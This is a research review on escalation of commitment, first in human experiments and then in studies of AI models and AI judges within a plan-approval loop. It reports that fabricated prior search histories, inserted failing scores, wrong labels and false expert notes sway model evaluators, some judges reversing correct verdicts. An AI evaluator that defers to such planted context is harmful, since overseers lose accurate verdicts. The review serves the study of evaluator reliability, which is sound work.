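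Arkes and Blumer prefer an explanation based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. People who have already lost a lot will therefore risk a little more for a chance of recovering their losses, much as bettors at a racetrack turn to long shots in the last race of the day. According to the theory, people also especially dislike losses that are certain, and cancelling a project makes its loss certain.

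Suppose that the displeasure of a loss and the pleasure of a gain both grow with the square root of the amount. The battery laboratory has lost $20 million on A. Another quarter would cost $2 million and have a one in ten chance of returning $18 million, so on average it would lose $200,000 more. For an evaluator who counts from the first quarter, stopping feels like −√20, or −4.47. Continuing leads either to a total loss of $22 million or, if it works, to one of $4 million:

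0.9 × (−√22) + 0.1 × (−√4) = −4.42

So continuing feels slightly better than stopping. An evaluator who counts from today compares zero with a 90% chance of losing $2 million and a 10% chance of gaining $16 million:

0.9 × (−√2) + 0.1 × √16 = −0.87

This evaluator stops, even though the money and the odds are the same for both evaluators and only the starting point differs. On this account, replacing the evaluator helps if the new one counts gains and losses from today, but not if it inherits a budget with a $20 million deficit and feels responsible for closing it.

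Prospect theory doesn't explain why people find it so hard to write off a loss. Arkes and Blumer think it is hard because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier money was wasted. They quote two United States senators who defended a half-finished waterway in 1981 by arguing that stopping would waste the money taxpayers had already spent. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but the senators evidently expected this argument to persuade people. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later experiments by Arkes, reproduced the results of two of the three experiments it tested. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

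If people escalate because they dislike waste, a new evaluator may escalate too. Arkes and Blumer suspect that people mind waste more when the money was their own or they were responsible for spending it, so this explanation predicts that a new evaluator will escalate less but won't stop entirely. Dislike of waste also gives anyone who wants a project to survive a reason to start spending early. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody would then stop them.

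Nearness to completion is different because it is a fact about the project. When a plane is 90% complete, a new president and an old one face the same remaining cost, so replacing the president should change nothing. In the plane stories, nearness to completion and spending rise together, so their effects can't be separated. A research loop may have no agreed end point, so every proposal could describe A as nearly done.

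Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey challenge the role of responsibility. They point out that people who choose an option usually prefer it, while people who inherit one include both those who would have chosen it and those who wouldn't. Suppose that people who like the failing division give it $12 million and people who dislike it give it $8 million, whoever made the first decision. Almost everyone who chose the division likes it, so that group averages about $12 million. If half of the inheritors like it, their group averages $10 million. The gap of about $2 million comes entirely from the groups' different opinions of the division, even though it looks like an effect of responsibility.

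*Preference-based escalation* (2009) reports two experiments in which people who hadn't made the decision but preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much as people who had made it. Responsibility for the decision had no effect beyond that of preference. On this view, replacing an evaluator helps only if the new one has a different opinion. A fresh run of the same AI model might favour A for the same reasons as in the first quarter. That wouldn't count as momentum, because the model would favour A even with no history to read, but the laboratory would be no closer to noticing a mistake.

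Approval may also commit people before they spend any money. Arkes and Blumer describe the low-ball technique, in which a salesman gets a customer to agree to buy a car at a discount and then withdraws the discount. The customer is then more willing to pay the higher price because they have already agreed to buy. Arkes and Blumer don't regard this as a sunk cost effect, since the customer has spent nothing and would lose nothing by leaving. The battery laboratory also approves a plan before paying for it, so if the estimate rose from $2 million to $3 million between the approval and the start of work, an evaluator might accept the increase because it had already approved the plan. A test that varied only past spending would not detect this.

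### Evaluators who inherit a decision

One version of Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment comes close to measuring how much of the sunk cost effect remains in a newcomer. Students read the same story, except that the company was called Acme Airlines and they were no longer its president. When Acme had already spent $10 million, 37 of 58 students (64%) thought it should finish the plane, compared with 85% of those who had played president. Arkes and Blumer report this as evidence that people are more prone to the sunk cost effect when they are personally involved.

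But the students who judged Acme were also less willing to start the plane from scratch. Only 2 of 37 (5%) approved, compared with 17% of the presidents. Past spending therefore raised approval by about 69 percentage points among presidents and about 58 among outsiders, so being an outsider removes roughly 10 of the 69 points and leaves 85% of the effect. If the presidents' 17% is the baseline for both groups, being an outsider removes about 22 points and leaves more than two thirds of the effect.

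These figures probably overstate the effect of sunk costs, because the outsiders were also considering a plane that was 90% finished. They also come from small groups answering hypothetical questions, and someone giving an opinion about Acme isn't quite in the position of a new manager who will answer for what happens next. Still, they give reason not to assume that a new evaluator starts afresh. The ski question gives a weaker hint of this, since paying for the trips made no detectable difference to which one students chose.

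Olivola (2018) noted that nearly all earlier research on sunk costs had assumed that only one's own investments matter, and studied whether other people's do too. In an example Białek and colleagues take from this work, people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake when somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. Because the eater had neither baked the cake nor paid for it, a desire to justify one's own decisions can't explain this. Dislike of waste can explain it, and would apply equally to an evaluator who learned from the files that earlier teams had spent ten quarters on A.

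Newcomers may also take on a predecessor's commitment. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, gave 55 students a version of Staw's task in which a predecessor had put $5 million into a division that then did worse than the alternative. The students took over and divided another $10 million. Those who had imagined what the predecessor was thinking and feeling when he decided gave his division an average of $5.29 million, compared with $3.87 million from those who had tried to be objective about his decision.

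That difference could mean that the instruction to be objective lowered spending, not that imagining BG's feelings raised it. In a further experiment, with 54 students, the comparison group therefore got neither instruction. The students wrote about a day in the life of a man called NS, and half of them tried to see the day through his eyes. They then learned that NS had hired an employee who had since done badly, and they set the employee's pay rise and extra holiday. Those who had taken NS's perspective were more generous to the employee, by about half a standard deviation.

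Even a general feeling of working with others increased escalation. Gunia and his co-authors asked 33 economics students to write about a task they had done either with other people or alone. In the investment exercise that followed, those who had written about working with others gave the failing division $5.45 million of the $10 million, while the rest gave $3.33 million. The first group also felt worse about themselves when they saw the results of a choice they hadn't made, which suggests that they had taken the failure personally.

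The experiments were small, and two of the three only just reached statistical significance, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The published article adds a fourth experiment, and Gunia and colleagues draw the same conclusion from all four, that changing the decision-maker may not be enough if the new one feels connected to the old one. They recommend using true outsiders. Olivola objects that they never properly tested whether other people's sunk costs cause escalation. All their participants inherited an investment, so the experiments compare two kinds of newcomer but don't show what either would have done without a prior investment.

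The unconnected newcomers gave a failing division between 33% and 39% of the money, so most of it went to the better alternative, while the connected newcomers split the money roughly evenly. If human evaluators behave similarly, how a laboratory hands over a project could matter as much as whether it does. Asking a new evaluator to sit with the old one and understand why A seemed like a good idea is a sensible way to pass on knowledge, but it is also close to the instruction that made students more loyal to BG's division.

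The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from banks. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years to see what happened to problem loans when senior managers left. A bank sets money aside as a provision when it expects trouble with its loans, and writes a loan off when it gives up on being repaid. Managers who escalate would put off both. Executive turnover predicted higher provisions and more write-offs, as one would expect if new managers were less attached to the old loans.

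Staw and colleagues also checked whether bad loans led to managers losing their jobs, and found that provisions and write-offs didn't predict turnover. Turnover and write-offs could still have had a common cause, such as a board that decided to clean up the bank by replacing its managers and pressing the new ones to admit the losses. New managers also have a selfish reason to recognise losses quickly, because their predecessors will get the blame and later results will look better by comparison. This would produce more write-offs even if nobody had escalated.

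This alternative matters for an approval loop. A manager who benefits from exposing a predecessor's mistakes may be too eager to drop a sound project, whereas a fresh run of an AI model gains nothing from exposing an earlier run's. If the improvement at the banks came from new managers' incentives, replacing one run of a model with another wouldn't reproduce it. The study shows that the new managers recognised more losses, but it doesn't show that they were right to, since some of those loans might have recovered.

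Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) examined whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, classes the outcome as mixed in its replication atlas entry for Staw's experiment. A mixed result fits the rest of the evidence better than full prevention or no benefit. Changing the evaluator removes whatever part of the effect comes from defending an earlier choice, but the new evaluator may still dislike waste, and may share the old evaluator's preferences or come to sympathise with them.

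Newcomers also bring histories from other projects. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments in which innovation managers had made an earlier mistake on a different product. Persisting with a failing project affected their later escalation differently from abandoning a promising one. So an evaluator moved from another team may not share A's history but still be reacting to something that went wrong elsewhere.

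### People who approve AI plans

Anthropic's data on Claude Code users don't show escalation. Testers blocked a planted dangerous command less often later in a session, but habit explains this better than attachment to earlier effort, because the command wasn't the next step in something they had invested in. Experienced users were ready to interrupt when something looked wrong, which is closer to earned trust.

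The users' frequent rejection of Claude's plans is harder to interpret. Users often see a plan before much work has been done, so they have little past effort to protect. The overall rejection rate also doesn't separate plans that continue a direction from plans that change it. A user might reject many opening plans and then approve every extension of the one they accepted.

The three explanations predict different patterns over a long session. If users approve plans out of habit, approval should rise for every kind of plan, including bad ones that would abandon the current approach. If the AI has earned their trust, approval should rise after good results and fall after bad ones, regardless of how much has been spent. If users are escalating their commitment, they should become more willing to approve plans that continue the current approach, even after poor results, but no more willing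 to approve plans that replace it.

A company could test this with ordinary coding work. Two groups of programmers would get the same half-finished program, test results and plan for continuing. The first group would have spent the previous two hours approving the plans that produced the program. The second would have spent two hours approving plans for an unrelated program, so that both groups were equally tired, and would then study the half-finished one until they knew it as well as the first group did. If the first group were more likely to approve the next plan, the difference would be the part of momentum that a new evaluator removes. To measure the part that remains with a new evaluator, the company would need a third group, made up of newcomers who believed that the half-finished program had cost nothing.

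## Whether AI evaluators are swayed by resources already spent

A language model has no career to protect, and a fresh run has no memory of approving anything, so several of the explanations for escalation in people should not apply to it. But models learn from text that people wrote, and plenty of it describes people who would not give up on a failing project. Researchers can test fairly easily whether models have learned to do the same, because they can ask a model the same question a thousand times. Their results range from models ignoring past spending entirely to models escalating in nearly every case, depending on what the prompt contains.

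### Staw's task with a model as the executive

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports four studies with 6,500 trials on one model, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o4-mini.

In the first study, the model played Staw's financial executive, with $10 million already invested in one of the two divisions and another $20 million to split between them. Each of the four conditions had 500 trials. The division with the earlier funding received these average amounts:

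| Who made the earlier choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, and slightly less when it had chosen the division itself. The students in Staw's experiment gave more to a failing division if they had chosen it.

The gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million may have little to do with responsibility for the first choice. When the model had made that choice, the prompt also warned that senior management was watching closely and that the model's job depended on sound judgment. This warning was absent when a predecessor had made the choice. The gap may instead arise because o4-mini answers more cautiously when threatened with dismissal.

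The study has no group without an earlier investment, but its averages allow a rough comparison. In Staw's materials, the two divisions' results swap places between the good and bad versions. If the same is true here, a declining division got $4.65 million on average when the model had funded it before, and $5.59 million (the rest of the $20 million) when the model had funded the other division. Past funding seems to have counted slightly against a division. That needn't be a bias, because a division that declined despite receiving $10 million for research is probably a worse investment than one that declined without it.

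In the second study, the model played a consultant. A vice president who had made the first investment alone now proposed putting new money into either the same division or the other one. After bad results, the model backed reinvestment in none of 500 trials, which fits the first study. The other results are harder to explain. When the division was failing, the model backed moving money to the other division in only 63 of 500 trials. When the division was recovering, it backed moving money in 429 of 500 trials and reinvesting in 28.

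An adviser who ignored sunk costs and followed the results would be unlikely to answer this way. Barkett and colleagues also count all 520 endorsements as support for escalation, although 492 were for plans to move the money elsewhere. It is unclear what was being measured, so the consultant study adds little to the first one.

### Two models in conversation, and an executive under pressure

The third study had two AI agents exchange three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly since the first investment. In one version, a vice president made the decision and an assistant advised. In the other, the agents were peers who decided together. The vice president escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) and the peers in 249 of 251 (99.2%).

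This may be the most worrying result for an approval loop, because in Drexler's design several models discuss a plan before anybody approves it. Even the vice president's 46.2% is a large change from the first study, where a lone model never gave its own failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If the figures are right, discussion made escalation much more likely, and having to agree with an equal made it nearly certain. Barkett and colleagues suggest that seeking consensus can reinforce a poor decision. Two copies of one model would be especially likely to agree, whatever the first proposed.

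But the reporting contains mistakes. The results table gives the average share of money for consumer products as 0.462 with a vice president in charge and 0.992 between peers, but the average over all trials as 0.487. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The two group averages are identical to the escalation rates, which suggests that somebody copied the rates into the wrong column. The text also gives about 68 as the number of trials in each group that would have escalated if rank made no difference. With 364 escalations in 500 trials, that number should be about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials without escalation.

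These errors don't affect the counts of 115 and 249, but they make it impossible to tell how much money the agents moved, so a reader can't properly compare the groups with the lone model. Somebody should repeat the study before anyone bases a design on the 99.2% figure.

The prompt in the fourth study instead described the executive as a finance chief who had championed one division for more than two decades. The division was declining while a rival gained ground. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and their reputation and job were at risk. They were also going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model then divided $50 million. It gave the declining division 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in 97.45% of the 2,000 trials.

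Barkett and colleagues did not test a version without the pressure. They compare the average with an even split, but nobody knows whether a neutral executive would have split this money evenly after reading the same facts about the divisions. A second group with the same business information and no troubled biography would have provided a baseline.

The stock options are a further problem because an executive whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish, forward-looking reason to fund it, whether or not the company has already spent money there. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the choice as a leader confronting sunk costs and thinking about a legacy, which comes close to telling it what sort of character to write.

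The number of trials is also less informative than it seems. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least half of the trials must have produced one of these two figures. Repeating a prompt 2,000 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but little evidence about how a persona with a different story would respond.

Still, the same model that withdrew money from failing divisions in one study gave them most of the money in another. A developer could accidentally cause the second result with a prompt that seems to give an evaluator harmless context, such as "You are the programme director who has led our work on direction A since the beginning."

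### When the prompt says that the prospects are poor

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk cost effect in OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B. The model read short business stories and chose whether to continue a project. Each story had two versions that differed only in a sentence about earlier investment, and Bose measured how much that sentence raised the rate of continuing.

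Bose tested the model under 12 conditions, with 160 responses in each. The conditions varied whether the prompt named the psychological experiment, whether the story was the textbook one or an invented equivalent, and whether the prompt gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. The sunk-cost effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. He puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

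Naming the experiment matters because a model's training data probably describes it and how people behaved. In the same benchmark, gpt-oss-120B never joined an obviously mistaken majority when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt announced a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, it joined the majority 83.3% of the time. The model could therefore reproduce a well-known human error when the prompt named the experiment, but it didn't do this with sunk costs.

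The stories make the decision easy, however, because they include explicit statements that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. They are therefore not the borderline cases that could reveal a small effect. People often continue anyway in such stories, so the null result does suggest that the model is less susceptible than people are. The result is weaker evidence about the battery laboratory's eleventh plan for A, because the laboratory's files contain no statement that A has poor prospects, and an evaluator has to work that out from ten quarters of measurements.

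Bose mentions a 2026 test of eight models by Pagliaro, which also found weak or negligible sunk cost effects. Broader collections of bias tests are less informative than their size suggests. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* covered 30 biases in 20 models with 30,000 paired tests, and found every bias in at least some of the models. The results are from 2024, and this finding doesn't show how many of the models escalated or how strongly.

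*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same set of tests on three older models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It pooled the results for sunk cost with those for anchoring, neglect of base rates and preference for the status quo. Wording meant to trigger one of these biases moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These averages don't show whether sunk costs swayed any of the models, because an average of 5 points could come from anchoring moving answers by 20 points and the other three biases having no effect. Huang and colleagues also found that prompts meant to counter these biases made the answers slightly less accurate, so telling a model to ignore past spending may not be a reliable fix.

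### Persistence in a repeated game

In most of these tests, an AI gives a verdict on a written story. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which progress builds up over many decisions, adapted from a game that psychologists designed to study why people stick with goals for too long.

The player fills fishing nets, each with a single kind of animal: crab, octopus or fish. On every turn the game offers a different amount of each, and the player takes one kind. Switching to another kind empties the net. A full net earns a point. The amounts offered change gradually and sometimes jump, so a player with a half-full net of crabs may do better to throw them back and collect octopus.

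The crabs already in the net are worth something because they bring the next point closer, so a player who keeps going may be right to do so. To account for this, Molinaro and colleagues calculated the value of abandoning the goal at each turn. They then estimated each player's indifference point, the value at which the player was equally likely to leave or stay. It is zero for an ideal player, positive for one who persists too long and negative for one who gives up too early.

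| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

These are averages, and each model played 40 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it changed goals in only 10 of its games, and only once in each. Centaur, which its developers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too readily and filled about half as many nets as people did. It also often failed to give a valid answer, so the switching may not be the only reason for its low score. Still, an evaluator can lose a lot by dropping directions too soon.

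The game resembles an approval loop more than the other experiments discussed so far, since the player decides again and again as progress accumulates. But it doesn't isolate the effect of past effort. A model might persist because it misjudges how soon the next net will be full, or because it tends to repeat its last action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also performed poorly in the study's main task, a game about discovering potion recipes, which suggests it has difficulty with such games in general. A version in which some players were given a half-full net would show whether having filled the net themselves makes players more likely to persist.

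### Ten searches along a dead end

Staw's task and Bose's stories state the alternative, but Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied models that have to find it. They gave search agents questions about invented people and organisations, so that no model could know the answers from its training. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The agent has 12 actions in total. With each one, it can either search a small collection of documents by keyword, seeing up to three results, or open a document and read it.

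The route to the answer goes from the event to the delegation that supplied its curator, then to her biography, and finally to the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories. Another route starts with the organising committee and ends at a different firm, unrelated to the answer.

Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu inserted ten searches into its context as though the agent had already made them, along with the results the search tool returns for those queries. In the dead-end condition, the searches followed the committee trail. In the neutral condition, they covered unrelated documents from the same collection, and the record had the same structure and nearly the same length as the dead-end record. Other runs started with no history. The inserted searches didn't count against the 12 actions, so the effort still needed to find the answer was the same in every condition, as it should be in a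 test for momentum.

An agent counted as having switched to the productive route if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from that route. Let p₀ be the switching rate with no history, p_N the rate with the neutral history and p_D the rate with the dead-end history. Then:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The total drop in switching is p₀ − p_D. Part of it, p₀ − p_N, occurs with any history of that length, perhaps because long contexts distract the model. The rest, p_N − p_D, comes from the content of the dead-end work. Without the neutral condition, a model that merely handles long prompts poorly would appear committed to its earlier work.

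Alibaba's Qwen3-Next shows why the split is useful. It switched for 100% of the questions with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead end. Of the total drop of 76.5 percentage points, 13 came with any long history and 63.5 came from the dead end. The other models switched every time both with no history and with the neutral one, so their entire drop came from the dead end:

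| Model | Switching rate after the dead end | Drop due to the dead end, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 23.5% | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |
| GLM-5 | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
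| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100.0% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

Each row is based on 194 to 200 questions. Claude Fable 5 is not included because its safety layer rejects fabricated tool histories. The effect is clear in eight of the nine models but usually modest, and citing only Qwen3-Next would be misleading. More capable models don't seem to be immune, since Opus 5 had the largest drop of the four Claude models.

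A run counted as a switch if it included at least one productive search. Opus 5 made none in 15% of cases, although it had 12 actions available and had made at least one every time it started fresh. Some of those runs may have stopped early and answered. The table also records switches rather than correct answers, so it doesn't show how many final answers were wrong because of the dead end.

Xiao and Yu also varied the length of the dead end, inserting two, five or ten searches. Qwen3-Next's switching fell sharply after only two. That is odd if the model is reacting to wasted effort, because ten wasted searches should matter more than two. It would make sense if the model uses the first few searches as a hint about where to look.

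They then tested whether it mattered who had done the earlier work. They rewrote the same dead-end steps as a list of notes, which one version introduced as the agent's own work so far and another as the notes of a previous assistant. None of the ten models, including Fable 5, which could take part in this test, showed a detectable difference in switching between the two versions. For eight of them, the results were statistically equivalent to within 5 points. Qwen3-Next had the largest gap, which fell just short of significance. It switched 8 points less often after another assistant's notes, the opposite of what would be expected if it were defending its own decisions.

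This result is weaker than it looks. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference is exactly zero, with an interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points. Xiao and Yu report the same interval for models that switched every time in both conditions. These three models therefore very probably switched every time, regardless of who had done the work, which left no room for ownership to have an effect. If so, ten lines of notes about the dead end never kept Opus 5 from switching, while a ten-step transcript did in 15% of cases. The experiment wasn't designed to compare notes with transcripts, but the difference would be worth testing.

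Parts of the set-up could also exaggerate the effect of the dead end. The committee trail is about the Norwick Trials, whereas the neutral documents are unrelated to the question. A model might follow the trail because it looks relevant, and might do the same if it had been given those pages without searching for them. The prompt also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, which an agent that follows instructions closely could interpret as an order to stay on the trail. The agent also spent no money and used up no budget, so "sunk cost" is a loose name for what the experiment measures.

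In an exploratory version, the agents did the early work themselves. The search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally. Only 25 of 200 Qwen3-Next runs made a sixth search before answering, and 24 of those switched, while 199 of 200 Opus 5 runs made a sixth search and about 85% switched. Qwen3-Next may look flexible here only because the runs that would have kept following the dead end had already stopped. This version also had no neutral comparison, so it can't confirm that real effort has the same effect as a fabricated record of it.

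### What an evaluator takes from an inherited file

There is little evidence that past spending alone makes recent models more willing to continue a project. A sentence about earlier investment had no effect on gpt-oss-120B, o4-mini took money away from divisions that had already received $10 million, and Qwen3-Next was less willing to continue after two wasted searches. Whether the earlier work was the model's own also seems to matter little, though the tests of this are weaker. o4-mini judged its own choices slightly more harshly, and the search agents treated another assistant's notes much like their own.

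The content of the history does seem to matter, since eight models behaved differently after reading dead-end records than after reading neutral records of matching length and structure. The harassed finance chief may be a related case, because backing the old division was the natural next step in the prompt's story. The talkative peers might be another, if their messages filled the context with arguments for the division they had funded, but that is a guess.

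The task also matters. The models did best when the prompt gave both options and the results or prospects of each. They did worse when a better option existed but they had to look for it without being prompted. This would explain how one model can show no sunk cost effect in a story while another keeps pursuing a failing approach for a whole search, without assuming that either is averse to waste. No single experiment has compared the two kinds of task on the same models, so the explanation remains an inference.

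For the battery laboratory, using a fresh run of the model as evaluator every quarter may therefore help less than bringing in a new person would. A fresh run removes only the commitment that comes from having made the earlier decisions, and that commitment already seems to be small in these models. The agents in the dead-end experiment had not run the ten earlier searches, which were fabricated, but they still followed the file they inherited.

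Deleting every mention of the $20 million from the laboratory's files would therefore probably change little. The evaluator would still see ten quarters of reports on A, written in A's vocabulary and full of suggestions for what to try next with A, but only a few paragraphs on B. The measurements in those reports are evidence about A and deserve weight. To test whether the rest of the material also affects approvals, the laboratory could provide the full reports in half of the runs and a one-page table of the same measurements in the other half. If A were approved more often with the full reports, something in them other than the measurements would be responsible.

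The generator may be more easily swayed by past spending than the evaluator. An evaluator compares plans it is given, as o4-mini did with the two divisions, whereas the generator has to think of the alternatives, as the search agents did. Suppose the generator reads ten quarters of work on A and writes twelve proposals, all of them for A. Even an impartial evaluator could then approve only A or nothing. A test that shows evaluators one fixed plan under different histories would find no momentum in this loop, even though the history had already determined which plans the evaluator saw.

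## How records of earlier approvals sway AI evaluators

Unlike the record of earlier work read by the search agents that followed a dead-end trail, the battery laboratory's files contain verdicts. Ten evaluators in a row approved direction A, and each left a score and a few sentences of reasons. A new evaluator could ignore the money spent on A and still favour it because of those approvals. Several experiments from 2026 show that earlier verdicts sway AI judges, meaning language models that score or approve other work. Where researchers tested both earlier approvals and earlier rejections, the rejections usually had more influence.

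### Evidence, precedent or anchor

An earlier verdict is evidence if whoever gave it knew something that the new evaluator doesn't. Suppose that a plan looks equally likely to be good or bad on paper, and that an earlier evaluator who inspected the laboratory approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. That evaluator's approval raises the chance that the plan is good to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

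A second approval based on separate information of the same quality would raise it to 88%, whereas one that simply followed the first would leave it at 73%. An earlier approval from the same model reading the same documents likewise adds little, because a new run can draw its own conclusions from those documents. Verdicts also go out of date. An approval from the first quarter concerned the first plan for A, so it is weak evidence of whether an eleventh is worthwhile.

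An evaluator could instead treat the verdict as a precedent and decide similar cases the same way. This is reasonable when people are entitled to equal treatment, as two customers with the same complaint are, or when a written rule is vague. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which past decisions guided judgments better than general rules did in most of the communities examined. A battery plan isn't entitled to equal treatment. Precedent can still justify holding A and B to the same standard, such as the same safety test, but not approving A again because it won before.

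The verdict could also act as an anchor, pulling a judgment toward a value seen beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical guess was 25% after the wheel showed 10 and 45% after it showed 65. Following a random number is never reasonable, but a genuine earlier score carries information, so seeing it can help raters whose own scores vary a lot become more consistent.

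### A failing score on file

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the communications company Infobip, tested whether an earlier score changes how AI judges rate a text. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts meant to be competent but not outstanding, with five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The judges worked under three conditions. They saw the text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was always a failing score and had nothing to do with the text's quality. They attempted 192,000 evaluations in all. The table compares the condition with a prior score to the one with no history:

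| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
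| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a failing score, although the effect was tiny in two of the seven. The two increases in acceptance are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The judges didn't know the prior scores were random, so they may have treated them as evidence. That evidence would have been weak, because each score supposedly belonged to an earlier attempt and the judge could read the whole revised text.

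It is also unclear whether the value of the prior score mattered. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the text was called a revision, and 4.36 when a prior score was also shown. The average was almost the same whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Ordinary anchoring should lower the score more when the prior score is 1.0, so GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. But on one summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score, as expected from anchoring. The attempt number appeared only alongside the prior score, so it could also have contributed.

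Every prior score was below the pass mark, so these results show rejection persisting. Approval might also persist after a passing score, but that is an inference, and the effect could be smaller. GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.25 with no history and an average of 3.82 when shown earlier failing scores. If the same trend continued above the pass mark, which Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test, a prior score of 4.5 would produce a new score of about 4.36. That would be a rise of about 0.1 points, compared with the drop of about 0.4 after failing scores.

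A test on Infobip's own data used categories instead of scores. People had labelled 441 samples as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. The samples came from a system that checks messaging campaigns, and an older AI classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those 222 when it judged them without seeing the classifier's labels. When it saw the wrong labels, it corrected only 25, or 48% fewer.

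GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong answer 65.8% of the time even without seeing the old label, and 81.5% of the time when it saw the label. Most of the repeated errors would therefore have occurred without the record, because the two models made the same mistakes. A laboratory that noticed its evaluators repeating earlier errors would need to check whether the models make the same mistakes independently before blaming the approval record.

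For the other 219 samples, which the classifier had judged correctly, Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied a false label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the false label in 17 of those 167 cases (10.18%). All 219 samples were drifting or prohibited, so some of the false labels were "compliant". These labels may therefore have led GPT-4.1 to approve some bad campaigns, but the reported totals don't separate those cases from the others.

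### Judges that can check the work

An evaluator that can inspect the results has less need of anyone else's verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges tools for examining work finished by AI agents, such as database changes, file reorganisations, web research and software repairs. Each judge assessed about 980 pieces of work, and automatic checks provided the correct verdicts. Each judge then assessed the same work again with a note in its instructions claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

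The false notes led Claude Opus 4.7 to reverse 38% of its correct verdicts (287 of 747). The rate was 28% for GPT-OSS-120B, 24% for Qwen3-235B and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but still failed the work, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Brown and colleagues had other models classify the reversals. By their classification, the two Claude judges had similarly found the right answer and then abandoned it in 67–75% of their harmful reversals.

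Some deference was justified, though, because every note contradicted the judge's own verdict and was therefore right whenever the judge had been wrong, about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.7 accepted 65% of the true notes and 38% of the false ones, while Sonnet 4.6 accepted 33% and 11%. Both may have accepted true notes more often because they were less sure of the verdicts they had got wrong. Sonnet made slightly more corrections than new errors, so its accuracy barely changed, while Opus's fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. A real expert would presumably be right more than a quarter of the time, so deferring to one would do less damage than this experiment suggests.

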